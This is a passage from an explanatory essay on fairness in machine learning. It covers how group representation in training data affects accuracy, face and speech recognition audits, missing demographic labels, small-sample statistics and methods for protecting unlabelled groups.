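The first term shrinks as the group's own sample grows. The second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever groups the examples come from, because groups share some patterns. The third, δ, is error that more data of the same kind can't remove. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. If engineers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero and data from other groups don't reduce the error. σ is zero when group membership is irrelevant to the task, so the mix of groups doesn't affect the error.

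The law implies that over-representing a small group in the training data can reduce the average error. If two groups are equally hard to learn and a = 1, the average error is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population should then supply about 19 per cent of the training data, because an extra example from a rare group reduces error more than an extra example from a common one. Giving wheelchair users extra weight therefore lowers the average error here, whereas it raised it with the single counter.

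Rolf and colleagues varied one group's share of the training data from nothing to everything in five datasets, keeping the size of the training set fixed. This isolates the effect of a group's presence in the data, which is very hard to do in Lerman's Camden, where poverty and missing data occur together. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, the error across all patients rose sharply once people aged 55 or over made up less than a fifth of the training data. Across the middle range of shares, the overall error barely changed, while each group's error could change considerably. A developer could therefore often improve accuracy for the worse-served group with almost no increase in the average error.

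The law's fitted constants varied a great deal. For pictures of animals and vehicles, accuracy on a group depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group. For book reviews, the total number of examples mattered too, so reviews of fantasy novels helped a model predict ratings of history books. The law is a rough guide at best. When the researchers used small pilot samples to decide how to collect 40,000 further reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent over ten attempts.

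One remedy that needs no new data is to count each minority example more heavily, though counting one speaker's recording ten times adds no information about how other speakers sound. In these experiments, reweighting helped most when a group was very scarce, but it helped less than a better-balanced dataset would have, and it made the book-review model worse.

A group's share of the training data sometimes makes no difference to a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had already learned from a random part of a dataset, varying a group's share of the new data from 0 to 100 per cent. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether the new data contained only older patients or none. A skin-image model, by contrast, was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source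 when the new data contained none from that source.

Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training nor the model's initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted the outcome. Alloula and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. If it encodes the X-rays of old and young patients in much the same way, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. But the starting models had already been trained on a random sample that would have included older patients, so the result shows only that a group already represented in training can sometimes do without more data.

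### When badly served users leave

These results all describe a single round of training. Hashimoto and colleagues asked what happens when developers keep retraining a system on data from its own users. In their model, a group's users in the next round are newcomers plus the existing users who stay, and fewer stay when the system's error on that group is higher.

The bank's counter shows how this can get worse each year. Suppose the bank starts with 600 standing customers and 400 wheelchair users, no one joins, and each year each group loses a fraction of its members equal to its error. With p = 0.4, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36, so 504 standing customers and 256 wheelchair users remain. Wheelchair users are now 34 per cent of the records. The bank resets the counter to match, their error rises to 0.44, and a year later they are 24 per cent of the records.

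Groups that are equally represented at first may not stay that way. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups began with the same number of users and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group with slightly fewer examples, so the next model fitted it slightly worse, and after 500 rounds that group supplied almost none of the data.

One experiment tested versions of a program that suggests the next word as someone types, each trained on about 366,000 tweets, with the share in African American English ranging from 10 to 90 per cent. Workers recruited online used the program to retype tweets in either African American English or standard American English, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. A training method that gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors, without knowing who wrote them, raised median satisfaction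 among those given the African American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. It also raised the share who would keep using the program from 70 to 85 per cent, with only a slight loss for the other group.

This is fairly weak evidence of a real spiral. The researchers used survey answers to simulate users leaving, and the workers were copying a dialect that they may not have spoken themselves. The spiral also requires that the developer trains on the users who remain and that unhappy users can leave, which a defendant cannot do when a court applies a risk score to her.

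### Gender Shades and later tests of face analysis

The best-known measurement of an accuracy gap is now a piece of history. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that labelled a face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the authors called the three lightest types "lighter" and the rest "darker". The programs, as they stood in the spring of 2017, had these error rates:

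| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy, between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent, hid nearly all of this. Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone to check whether poor photography explained the errors, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits. South Africa's portraits were consistent, and its members' skin tones varied most. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker women there and no one from the other groups.

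*Gender Shades* could not establish that skewed training data cause skewed errors, though people often cite it as proof, because none of the three companies said what data it had used. The paper did show that people with lighter skin made up 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of two public datasets that researchers used to test facial analysis programs. A company that tested its program on such data could overlook the errors. Skewed training data remain the most likely cause of those errors, but a shortage of dark skin alone can't fully explain them, since Face++ did marginally better on darker men than on lighter ones. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that go with darker skin may also have been rare in the training data.

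According to Rolf and colleagues, companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their programs had failed, which often raised overall accuracy. In one later attempt to diversify face data, contractors photographed homeless people.

Later audits mostly examined a different task, face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested programs on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases, and it has kept testing since. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, which draws on results up to March 2026, reports that the error rate in one standard test fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025.

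False matches, in which a program mistakes two different people for the same person, are still many times more common for some groups than for others. The best program of March 2025 falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the top ten programs, the false match rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The rate of missed matches varied much less between groups.

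The most extreme ratio calls for some caution because it divides one noisy estimate for a narrow group by another. Mislabelled passport photographs can also look like false matches, and they may be more common in some countries. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the report's authors that error rates in practice differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. Ratios also matter less as errors become rare. If a program makes one mistake in a billion for one group and two in a billion for another, hardly anyone will notice. But police often search with blurred surveillance images, for which error rates are far higher and nobody has measured the group differences well.

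Under-representation is a plausible cause of false matches. A program trained on very few Black faces has little data for learning to tell them apart, so it may treat dark skin itself as the identifying feature. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists a shortage in the training data as one possible cause of such errors. Programs from East Asia have done better on East Asian faces, while Western programs have done better on white ones. This may be the best evidence for the explanation, though developers in the two regions could differ in other ways.

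A training set with equal numbers of faces from each group can still be unbalanced in other ways. BUPT-Balancedface contains equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. The Federation of American Scientists found that differences between groups had shrunk over successive versions of some leading companies' programs and grown in those of others. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that gaps were narrowing among the newest programs for estimating age from a photograph.

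### Dialects, languages and ancestry

Engineers score speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites rates for African American English of 30 per cent in picture descriptions, 39 per cent in retold stories and 52.8 per cent in recordings from a large public collection. All three come from wav2vec 2.0, a model Facebook released in 2020, so they are weak evidence of how today's best systems perform. They also come without a matching figure for other speakers, so they cannot show a gap in accuracy.

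Differences within the dialect are more informative because error rates were higher for utterances with more of its distinctive pronunciation and grammar, as a shortage of such speech in the training data would produce. Error rates were also higher for younger speakers than for older ones, which the paper links to reduced consonants (as in "tes" for "test") and endings such as "walkin'". *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) examines how much of the problem is pronunciation and how much is grammar. The answer affects what data a developer should collect, because text can help with grammar but only recordings can help with pronunciation.

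Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that consistent failure on non-standard speech is a form of disrespect that compounds older injustices. They say that distinguishing between ways of speaking is morally neutral but becomes harmful discrimination when a system keeps misrecognising the same dialects. They think speech differs from other cases because failures take up the speaker's time ("temporal taxation"), break the flow of conversation, and affect something closely tied to the speaker's identity.

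Error rates don't always reflect the time speakers lose. A caller who has to repeat her address four times may end the call with a perfect transcript, and she would count as well served in a test of the final result. By Fraser's definition, that lost time can amount to misrecognition regardless of intent. Choi and Choi conclude that developers should treat all varieties of speech as legitimate, which requires more than equal error rates.

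Large language models have a similar problem with languages. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers but relatively little text online, so its share of a model's training text is far smaller than its share of potential users. Engineers call such languages low-resource. The second term in Rolf and colleagues' law helps a good deal here, because a model that has learned arithmetic or chemistry largely from English can often apply it in Yoruba. Idiom, spelling and local knowledge depend more on the first term, since they have to come from Yoruba speakers. Models also split text into short units before processing it. Engineers derive these units from the most common text, so a sentence in a low-resource language usually breaks into more pieces and takes more computation to process.

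In genetics, data from one population seems to be of limited help in making predictions for others. A polygenic score predicts someone's risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, which researchers estimate from large studies whose participants are mostly of European descent. Many of these variants are markers that people tend to inherit together with a variant that causes the disease, and the link between marker and cause differs between populations. A score that works well in Europeans therefore usually predicts less well in people of other ancestries, particularly African ancestry. Adding another hundred thousand Europeans to a study improves the estimates for Europeans but doesn't show which markers would work in other populations.

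### When more data is the wrong remedy

A gap in accuracy between groups can have causes other than a shortage of data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts that call for different remedies. *Variance* is error that comes from the particular sample the model was trained on, and more examples reduce it. *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is error that remains because the type of model is too simple to fit the group, and a more flexible model reduces it. *Noise* is error that remains however good the model and however large the sample, because the recorded variables do not fully predict the outcome. If two groups differ in noise, equalising their errors requires measuring new variables or deliberately making predictions worse for one group.

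The bank's counter illustrates the difference. If a program has to predict which height a customer needs and nothing in the records distinguishes wheelchair users from other people, ten times as many of the same records will leave the errors at p² and (1 − p)². One extra field could remove them. (A field that exists but is blank for a particular customer is a separate problem.)

Chen and colleagues found that more training data could close some accuracy gaps but only narrow others. When they used American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, the model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40 per cent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated that some of it would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women and 16 per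 cent of the high-earning men, perhaps because the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men. More detailed job categories might help there. In predicted ratings for book reviews, the error was larger for female authors, but it seemed that enough extra examples could eliminate the difference.

"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" includes a hospital study in which a group's share of the data clearly did not decide how accurate the model was for that group. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, of whom 70.8 per cent were white and 3.4 per cent Hispanic. It was most accurate for the Hispanic patients. Accuracy for small groups tended to be either especially high or especially low, and among cancer patients the error rate ranged from 12 to 30 per cent between ethnic groups.

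More data can make a model worse. Rolf and colleagues removed one study from their collection of skin-lesion images, although it supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Performance on the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 means the model always ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. Every image in the removed study was benign, so including it may have skewed the model's estimate of how common cancer was. Extra examples also don't help if labelers consistently misdescribe the group, because the model will then learn the misdescription more precisely. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not address that problem.

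The scaling law depends on members of a group resembling one another enough for one member's data to improve predictions for the others. Disabled people are too varied for this, and even people with the same condition may be. Two men with cerebral palsy may both have speech that strangers find hard to follow, but one may slur his consonants while the other pauses in the middle of words. Suppose a developer records 10,000 speakers, of whom 200 have impaired speech, in proportion to the population. If the impaired speech varies in a hundred different ways, the model has two examples of each. A sample ten times larger would give it twenty of each, but still none of a pattern that only one person has. Such small numbers also make it hard to audit how well the system works for disabled users.

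Engineers often discard outliers, examples far from the rest, because many of them are recording errors. This can make under-representation worse, because data from a person whose speech or movement is very unusual looks the same as an error. Hashimoto and colleagues instead give the worst-fitting examples more weight. They admit that their method can't easily distinguish a neglected minority from corrupted or malicious data, and they leave open whether any method can protect unknown groups and resist bad data at once. For the man who pauses in the middle of words, a recogniser that he can adapt with half an hour of his own speech would probably help more than recordings of a thousand strangers.

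## Why unequal treatment cannot be measured without group labels

Buolamwini and Gebru could report that Microsoft's program misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women only because a dermatologist had assigned a skin type to every portrait. Without those labels, they would have had a single error rate for all 1,270 politicians. The epistemic reading, in its strictest form, is that nobody can compare how a system treats different groups without labels.

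### An error rate with nobody in it

A group fairness measure is a statistic, such as an error rate or an approval rate, that an auditor compares between groups. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, define the error rate of a program h on a group g as

err(h, g) = P(h(x) ≠ y | g(x) = 1)

Here x is the program's data about a person, h(x) is its prediction, y is the truth, and g(x) = 1 means that the person belongs to the group. To calculate the group's error rate, an auditor divides the number of group members the program got wrong by the total number of group members. If the test data contain no members, the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The auditor also cannot calculate it if the data contain members but nobody has labelled them.

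Some measures require known outcomes for group members, as well as group labels. The false positive rate, for example, counts only people for whom the true answer is "no". A lender that wants to know how often it wrongly predicts default among Roma applicants therefore needs records of Roma borrowers who repaid. If it has never lent to Roma applicants, it has no such records, even if it has many of their applications on file.

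An undefined rate rarely appears in an audit as a warning. Software that builds a table of error rates by group makes a row for each group it finds in the data, so a missing group has no row, and a manager looking for bad numbers won't see one. A formal definition of fairness can have the same effect. Globus-Harris and colleagues call a program fair if, for every group,

w × |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate| ≤ γ

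where γ is the tolerance and w is the share of the population who are in the group and for whom the true answer is "no". Suppose γ is 0.01 and w is 0.005. The difference between two rates can't exceed 1, so the left side can't exceed 0.005, and the program passes even if it wrongly flags every one of these people. The researchers included w on purpose, because error rates for small groups are hard to estimate. They note that one could instead drop w and make promises only about groups above a certain size, which would leave the same people out.

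Regulators make similar allowances. New York City requires a published bias audit for automated hiring tools, with results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. According to Tomar's *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. With 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 150 people, which is large enough to reveal a serious gap. The law does at least require the audit to state how many people's category is unknown.

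An investigator can find some unequal treatment without existing group labels. If a bank's rules require a husband's signature, she only has to read them. She can also supply the labels herself by sending an employer pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But she has to know which group to test for, and this method works only where she can submit invented cases. She still needs labels to establish a difference in how a system treats the real people who pass through it.

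### Too few people to tell

A group can be present and labelled and still be too small to measure. Suppose an auditor knows almost exactly, from many thousands of cases, that a program makes errors for 8 per cent of the majority. She then tests the program on a minority group.

| People tested | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
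| 60 | 9 | 15% | 8.1% to 26% |
| 500 | 75 | 15% | 12% to 18% |

The interval is the range of true error rates reasonably consistent with the result. The intervals here use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. With 3 errors among 20 people, the minority's true error rate could be lower than the majority's or more than four times as high. A program with a true error rate of 8 per cent would make three or more errors in a sample of 20 about one time in five. With 75 errors among 500 people, the whole interval is well above 8 per cent, and the auditor can say that the program works worse for this group.

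The row with no errors is the most likely to mislead, because a perfect score on 20 people is compatible with a true error rate twice the majority's. Even 60 people are only just enough. If the group's true error rate is 15 per cent, a sample of that size will reveal the gap only about half the time, because chance will often produce eight errors or fewer.

These numbers get much worse when auditors look at combinations of groups, which they sometimes have to do. A firm might have 100 applicants each who are Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and interview all the white women and Black men but nobody else. Half the applicants of each race and half of each sex would get interviews, so separate audits by race and by sex would both find equal interview rates. Computer scientists call this "fairness gerrymandering".

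Checking every combination of attributes requires data on a great many people. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, point out that five attributes with four options each make 1,024 combinations. Sixty people in each would require a test set of 61,440, even if they were spread evenly. Globus-Harris and colleagues found a way to correct a program for ten overlapping groups with ten adjustments, one for each group, whereas the obvious method needs a separate decision threshold for each of the 1,024 overlaps. Their correction takes less computation, but an auditor can't use it to learn how the program treats the eleven people in one particular overlap.

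Tomar's experiments show how noisy such comparisons can be. He trained programs on American census survey data to predict outcomes such as income and employment, and applied several methods meant to reduce bias. When a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made things worse for some combination of the two in 69.9 per cent of cases. But the same pattern appeared 55.0 per cent of the time when he simply retrained an ordinary program with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people. In a comparable test, the worst-served combination of race and sex changed between one such run and the next in 58.4 per cent of cases, even though a typical combination had about 160 people in the test data. An auditor who finds that a program is worst for Asian men, for example, may get a different answer if she repeats the audit.

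### What companies know about their users

Companies seldom have the group labels their auditors most want. Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness at 26 organisations, and almost all of them described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. A product manager in social media said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had users' age and gender, but few had their race, except in employment, health care and parts of finance.

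Labels are missing partly for legal reasons. European privacy law gives race extra protection that it doesn't give age or gender, and American companies with European users tend to be cautious. Lawyers also worried that a company that measured bias without a plan to fix it would be creating evidence against itself. Other reasons concern trust. One interviewee expected users to ask why a company already "in trouble with data" wanted to know whether they were white or Black. The researchers found many of their interviewees through their own professional networks, and most of them worked in the United States, so the interviews are better evidence of why labels are missing than of how often they are missing.

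One remark from the interviews directly supports the epistemic reading. A manager in finance said that regulations prohibit discrimination by sexuality, but regulators don't enforce the rule because they understand that lenders can't easily get the data. In practice, nobody is checking whether gay borrowers get the equal treatment they are legally entitled to.

*Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) compares credit, employment and health care in the United States and finds no consistent principle behind who records which demographic data. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex, while the law largely stops other consumer lenders from doing so. When Congress wanted to know in 2007 whether credit scores disadvantaged minorities, the Federal Reserve had to join a national sample of credit records to Social Security files, which had never been done. Large employers,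 by contrast, report the race and sex of their staff every year. By 2017 nearly 70,000 were filing reports covering more than 50 million people, and researchers have used the data to track occupational segregation over decades.

In health care the pressure came mostly from doctors and insurers who wanted to narrow gaps in patients' health. Hospitals often ask for race, ethnicity and language when they admit someone. Andrus and colleagues heard about a hospital model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff investigated and found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish leaflets about the infection. If the hospital had deleted the language field to keep its model neutral, staff would probably not have noticed the problem.

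The sepsis case is a single anecdote, and Bogen and colleagues claim only that measurement is "often a precondition" for improvement. They say their three case studies don't show that collecting labels made outcomes fairer. Occupational segregation fell after employers began reporting, but it may have fallen for other reasons.

People asked for a group label may not give one, and those who don't may differ from those who do. *Fairness Risks for Group-conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024) gives the example of older people who prefer not to state their age when applying for an entry-level job. If accepted and rejected older applicants are equally likely to leave it blank, an auditor has fewer of them to study but can still estimate their rejection rate. If the rejected ones are more likely to leave it blank, her estimate will be too low. Suppose a firm rejects 50 of 100 older applicants,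 and 40 of the rejected and 10 of the accepted left their age blank. The firm rejected only 10 of the 50 whose age the auditor knows, so she reports a rejection rate of 20 per cent when the real one is 50.

The labels people supply may not mean what an analyst assumes. One social media company in the interviews offered users "male", "female", "unknown" and "custom gender". The product manager warned colleagues that "custom" did not mean non-binary, and that "unknown" covered both people who had declined to answer and people who never got round to it.

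### Groups that researchers leave out

Fairness researchers choose their own data, but the datasets they use often leave out protected characteristics. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 142 papers on fair machine learning and the 36 datasets used in them. No dataset recorded religion, although every anti-discrimination text they consulted, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to American lending law, protects it. Three datasets recorded disability, but none of the papers used that information.

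Researchers also removed small groups that the data did contain. The clearest example is the dataset that ProPublica journalists published on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. It covers six racial categories, and 59 papers gave enough detail for Simson and colleagues to determine how those categories were handled. Thirty-eight papers discarded some of the people, 20 merged groups, and one left the data unchanged. In 53 of the papers only two groups remained, so Asian and Native American defendants were either dropped or counted as "other".

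The dataset has so few Asian and Native American defendants that their error rates would be nearly meaningless, for the reasons shown in the table above, and publishing figures for very small groups can expose individuals. These are reasons to omit the groups, but few papers took the alternatives of reporting a wide interval or stating whom they left out and why. Most of the papers date from 2021 or earlier. A smaller check of work from 2023 found similar practices, apart from a quick move to newer census-based datasets.

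How researchers define a group can matter as much as whether they include it. Nine papers used the same records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing but prepared them in seven ways. Some compared customers by age, with different cut-offs for "young", and others by job or marital status. Simson and colleagues ranked 13 models under each version. The accuracy rankings largely agreed across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the fairness rankings were practically unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. In addition, ten of 22 papers that used a set of German credit records claimed to have extracted each borrower's sex from a column that doesn't contain it.

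In medicine, images often reach researchers without group labels. David Wen and colleagues reviewed public collections of skin cancer images for *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022 and found more than 100,000 images that anyone could download. About three-quarters came with the patient's age and sex, but only about 2 per cent recorded skin type, and fewer still recorded ethnicity. Of the images with a recorded skin type, eleven showed brown or black skin.

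There may have been many more than eleven such images among those without a skin-type label, although the countries that supplied most of the images make this doubtful. Without these labels, a developer who tests a cancer detector on the collections can calculate its accuracy for women and for the over-sixties but not for dark-skinned patients. Some newer collections have more labels. Google's SCIN dataset, released in 2024, has more than 10,000 photographs of skin conditions that members of the public took themselves, many with the contributor's own account of their skin type. Specialists can also estimate skin type from a photograph afterwards, as the dermatologist did for *Gender Shades*, but they can't recover a patient's ethnicity or disability that way.

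### Guessing the label

When a company has no record of people's race, it can try to infer it. American regulators and lenders use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose half the Americans with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A man with that surname lives in a district that is home to 1 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in every 10,000 white Americans. The odds that he is Black are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. This calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated.

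Guessing group labels when none are recorded can send compensation to the wrong people. In 2013 two federal agencies found that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. An $80 million settlement had to be shared out, but there was no record of which customers belonged to a minority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guessed from names and addresses. Bogen and colleagues report that some white customers received compensation cheques for racial discrimination. Presumably some of the borrowers Ally had overcharged got nothing.

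Wrong guesses also distort the measurement. Suppose a lender overcharges 1,000 Black borrowers by $300 each and doesn't overcharge 1,000 white borrowers, and the auditor's method guesses race wrong for a fifth of each group. The 1,000 people it marks as Black include 200 white borrowers, so their average overcharge is $240. The 1,000 it marks as white include 200 Black borrowers, so their average is $60. The auditor therefore measures a gap of $180, when the real gap is $300.

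Guesses about race can also exaggerate a gap. If a lender charges more to everyone in mostly Black districts, a method that relies on the district will tend to mark as Black the people who pay more, including some of their white neighbours. The Black borrowers it misses tend to live among white people and may well be richer than those it finds. An auditor can limit these errors by keeping the probabilities and using them only for totals, never to label individuals. Experts on health data recommend this for insurers, who often estimate race because few patients volunteer it.

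A guessed label is better than a true one in one situation, when discrimination depends on how people are perceived. Hosts on a rental site who turn guests away because of their race, for example, act on the race they see in the photograph. One consultant interviewed by Andrus and colleagues had faced this problem and expected a backlash if the public learned that a company was guessing its users' race. Interviewees in recruitment were appalled by the idea of guessing at all. A lender also cannot work out from surnames and addresses who is gay or has epilepsy.

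### Paying people for their labels

Instead of guessing people's group labels, researchers can ask for them. Sony AI did so with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it published in *Nature* in November 2025. Alice Xiang, who led the project, was also the senior author of the interview study by Andrus and colleagues. FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They agreed to this use of their pictures, were paid and may withdraw later. They also stated their own age, pronouns and ancestry.

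Developers can use FHIBE to test programs that detect faces, compare them or describe pictures. Detailed labels help developers find errors and explain them. For example, some programs were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the FHIBE team traced part of this to women's more varied hairstyles, a cause that developers can address.

However, FHIBE's 1,981 people make small groups once an auditor combines labels. Five age bands, two sets of pronouns and six skin types make 60 combinations, with an average of 33 people in each, and some will have far fewer. The people in FHIBE are also volunteers. The dataset can show that a face-matching program makes more errors for one group of them than for another, but not what happened to the people a particular police force searched for last year. Finding that out requires labels for those people, who may have good reasons to refuse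 to provide them.

### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that most research on fairness in AI assumes developers know everyone's group. A smaller body of work tries to achieve fairness without those labels. In the best-known approach, by Hashimoto and colleagues, a next-word prediction program served writers of African American English better without any record of who they were.

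The idea is to train against the worst plausible mixture of users. Imagine changing how much each person in the data counts, so that some count for more and others for less. A minority is one such reweighting, in which its members count for a lot and everyone else for nothing. If a program does tolerably well under every reweighting up to a certain size, it must do tolerably well for any group whose reweighting is that size or smaller, whoever they are. In the version that Hashimoto and colleagues proved, a group that makes up a share α of the population is covered if the allowed reweighting, on their scale, goes up to

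(1/α − 1)²

This figure is 16 for a group that makes up 20 per cent of the population, 361 for one that makes up 5 per cent, and 9,801 for one that makes up 1 per cent. So the developer has to decide in advance how small a group to protect, and each reduction in that size makes the task much harder. At 9,801, the program has to account for mixtures made up almost entirely of a few odd records, many of which will be mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can control a group's error if its share of the data shrinks towards zero.

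Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid giving extra weight to clerical errors in the data. They trained a second program to find areas of the data where the first program's errors cluster, and made the people in those areas count for more in the first program's training. Errors that affect a neglected group should tend to cluster among people with similar jobs or postcodes, whereas clerical errors can occur anywhere.

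They tested this on three datasets and scored each model by how reliably it ranked a person with the outcome above a person without it, where 1 is perfect. The table shows each model's score for its lowest-scoring group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues' method | Lahoti and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US census) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school admissions | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
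| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

For Hashimoto and colleagues' method, these results come from the better of two settings that Lahoti and colleagues tried. The gains are small, though larger for the smallest group in the census data, whose score rose from 0.875 to 0.942. On COMPAS, both methods left the worst-served group slightly or considerably worse off.

Lahoti and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of detecting groups in COMPAS. A simple model could correctly predict someone's race from the other information 90 per cent of the time in the census data and 94 per cent of the time in the law school data, but only 61 per cent of the time in COMPAS. The explanation is plausible, but these percentages overstate the contrast. About 85 per cent of the people in the census data are white, so a model that always answered "white" would be right about 85 per cent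 of the time. The outcomes in COMPAS are also unreliable, because they record who was arrested again, not who offended again, and both methods are known to do badly with such data.

If the explanation is right, though, these methods still depend on a kind of label. They can help Black workers in census data because jobs, education and marriage partly reveal who is Black. Lahoti and colleagues accept that they cannot promise anything for a group that the data does not reveal in this way.

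They hid race and sex from the program during training, but they also needed the real labels for both to calculate the scores in the table. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023), which proposes a method for data in which few people have labels, likewise assumes that everyone in the test data has one. A company with no labels could use any of these methods, but it could not tell whether it had got the census result or the COMPAS one.

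Tomar hid some or all of the group labels from the programs during training and looked at how often his audit then recommended a different method for reducing bias. The recommendation changed in 37.3 per cent of comparisons, but it also changed in 53.8 per cent when he reran the audit with every label in place. Missing labels in training therefore seem to do less damage than one might fear, at least when an audit is this unstable to begin with. But the audit still used the true labels to measure each method and pick one, so Tomar has not shown that anyone can measure unfairness without them.

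### Groups with no examples

All these methods need the group's members to be somewhere in the data. Researchers call groups that are missing altogether "invisible demographics". Pregnant women are an example, because drug trials often exclude them for safety.

*Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem with handwritten digits, where colour stands in for a person's group. A program had to tell twos from fours. In training it saw green twos, purple twos and green fours, but never a purple four. An ordinary program learns from this that purple means two. When the test included purple fours, the standard methods did no better than chance on purple digits.

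Kehrenberg and colleagues gave their program a second pile of digits with all four combinations of digit and colour but no labels. The program sorted this pile into clusters, then learned to describe digits so that a rival program couldn't identify which pile they came from. This required ignoring colour, because colour distinguished the piles. Its accuracy on the worst-served colour then stayed at about 95 per cent or above in all 30 attempts.

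They next removed every purple digit from the training data. The method still usually worked, but its performance became "hit-or-miss" and some attempts failed badly. The data no longer ruled out a solution that wrongly grouped green twos with purple fours. The method also requires the number of groups in advance, and the researchers warn that clustering can easily overlook a small group in favour of a larger but less meaningful one. On photographs of celebrities, clustering identified the missing combination of sex and expression only about 60 per cent of the time.

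Even in the hardest version, purple digits were missing only from the training data, and the second pile was full of them. If nobody had collected any purple digits, the program would have had nothing to work from, and the researchers would have had no test that could show it failing.

Some protection is therefore possible without group labels, but hardly any is possible for groups missing from the data. The evidence for protection without labels is real but limited. It consists of results from a next-word prediction program, modest gains on two of Lahoti and colleagues' three datasets, and results on images of coloured digits, all confirmed using group labels. The argument that missing groups can hardly be protected rests more on arithmetic than on experiments, because an error rate is undefined for a group with no members in the data. A program may still work perfectly well for a missing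 group if its members resemble the people in the training data, as a chest X-ray model trained on younger patients might for older ones. Confirming this would require X-rays of older patients and a record of their ages.

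## People about whom a system has no data

A well-trained model can be equally accurate for every group an auditor checks and still be useless to a particular person because it has no information about her. A lender's program may predict defaults well for millions of borrowers, but if it relies on past repayments, it has no basis for assessing a woman who has never borrowed.

Catherine Tucker's term for this failure is algorithmic exclusion. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, separates it from bias with a standard equation:

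Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether someone will repay a loan. X is the data about that person, β is the set of weights the system learned from other people, and ε is error. Most work on algorithmic bias concerns β. A hiring program may give too much weight to a four-year degree, or a speech recogniser may have learned poor weights for women's voices from too few recordings. Exclusion happens when the person's X is missing, even if the weights are good.

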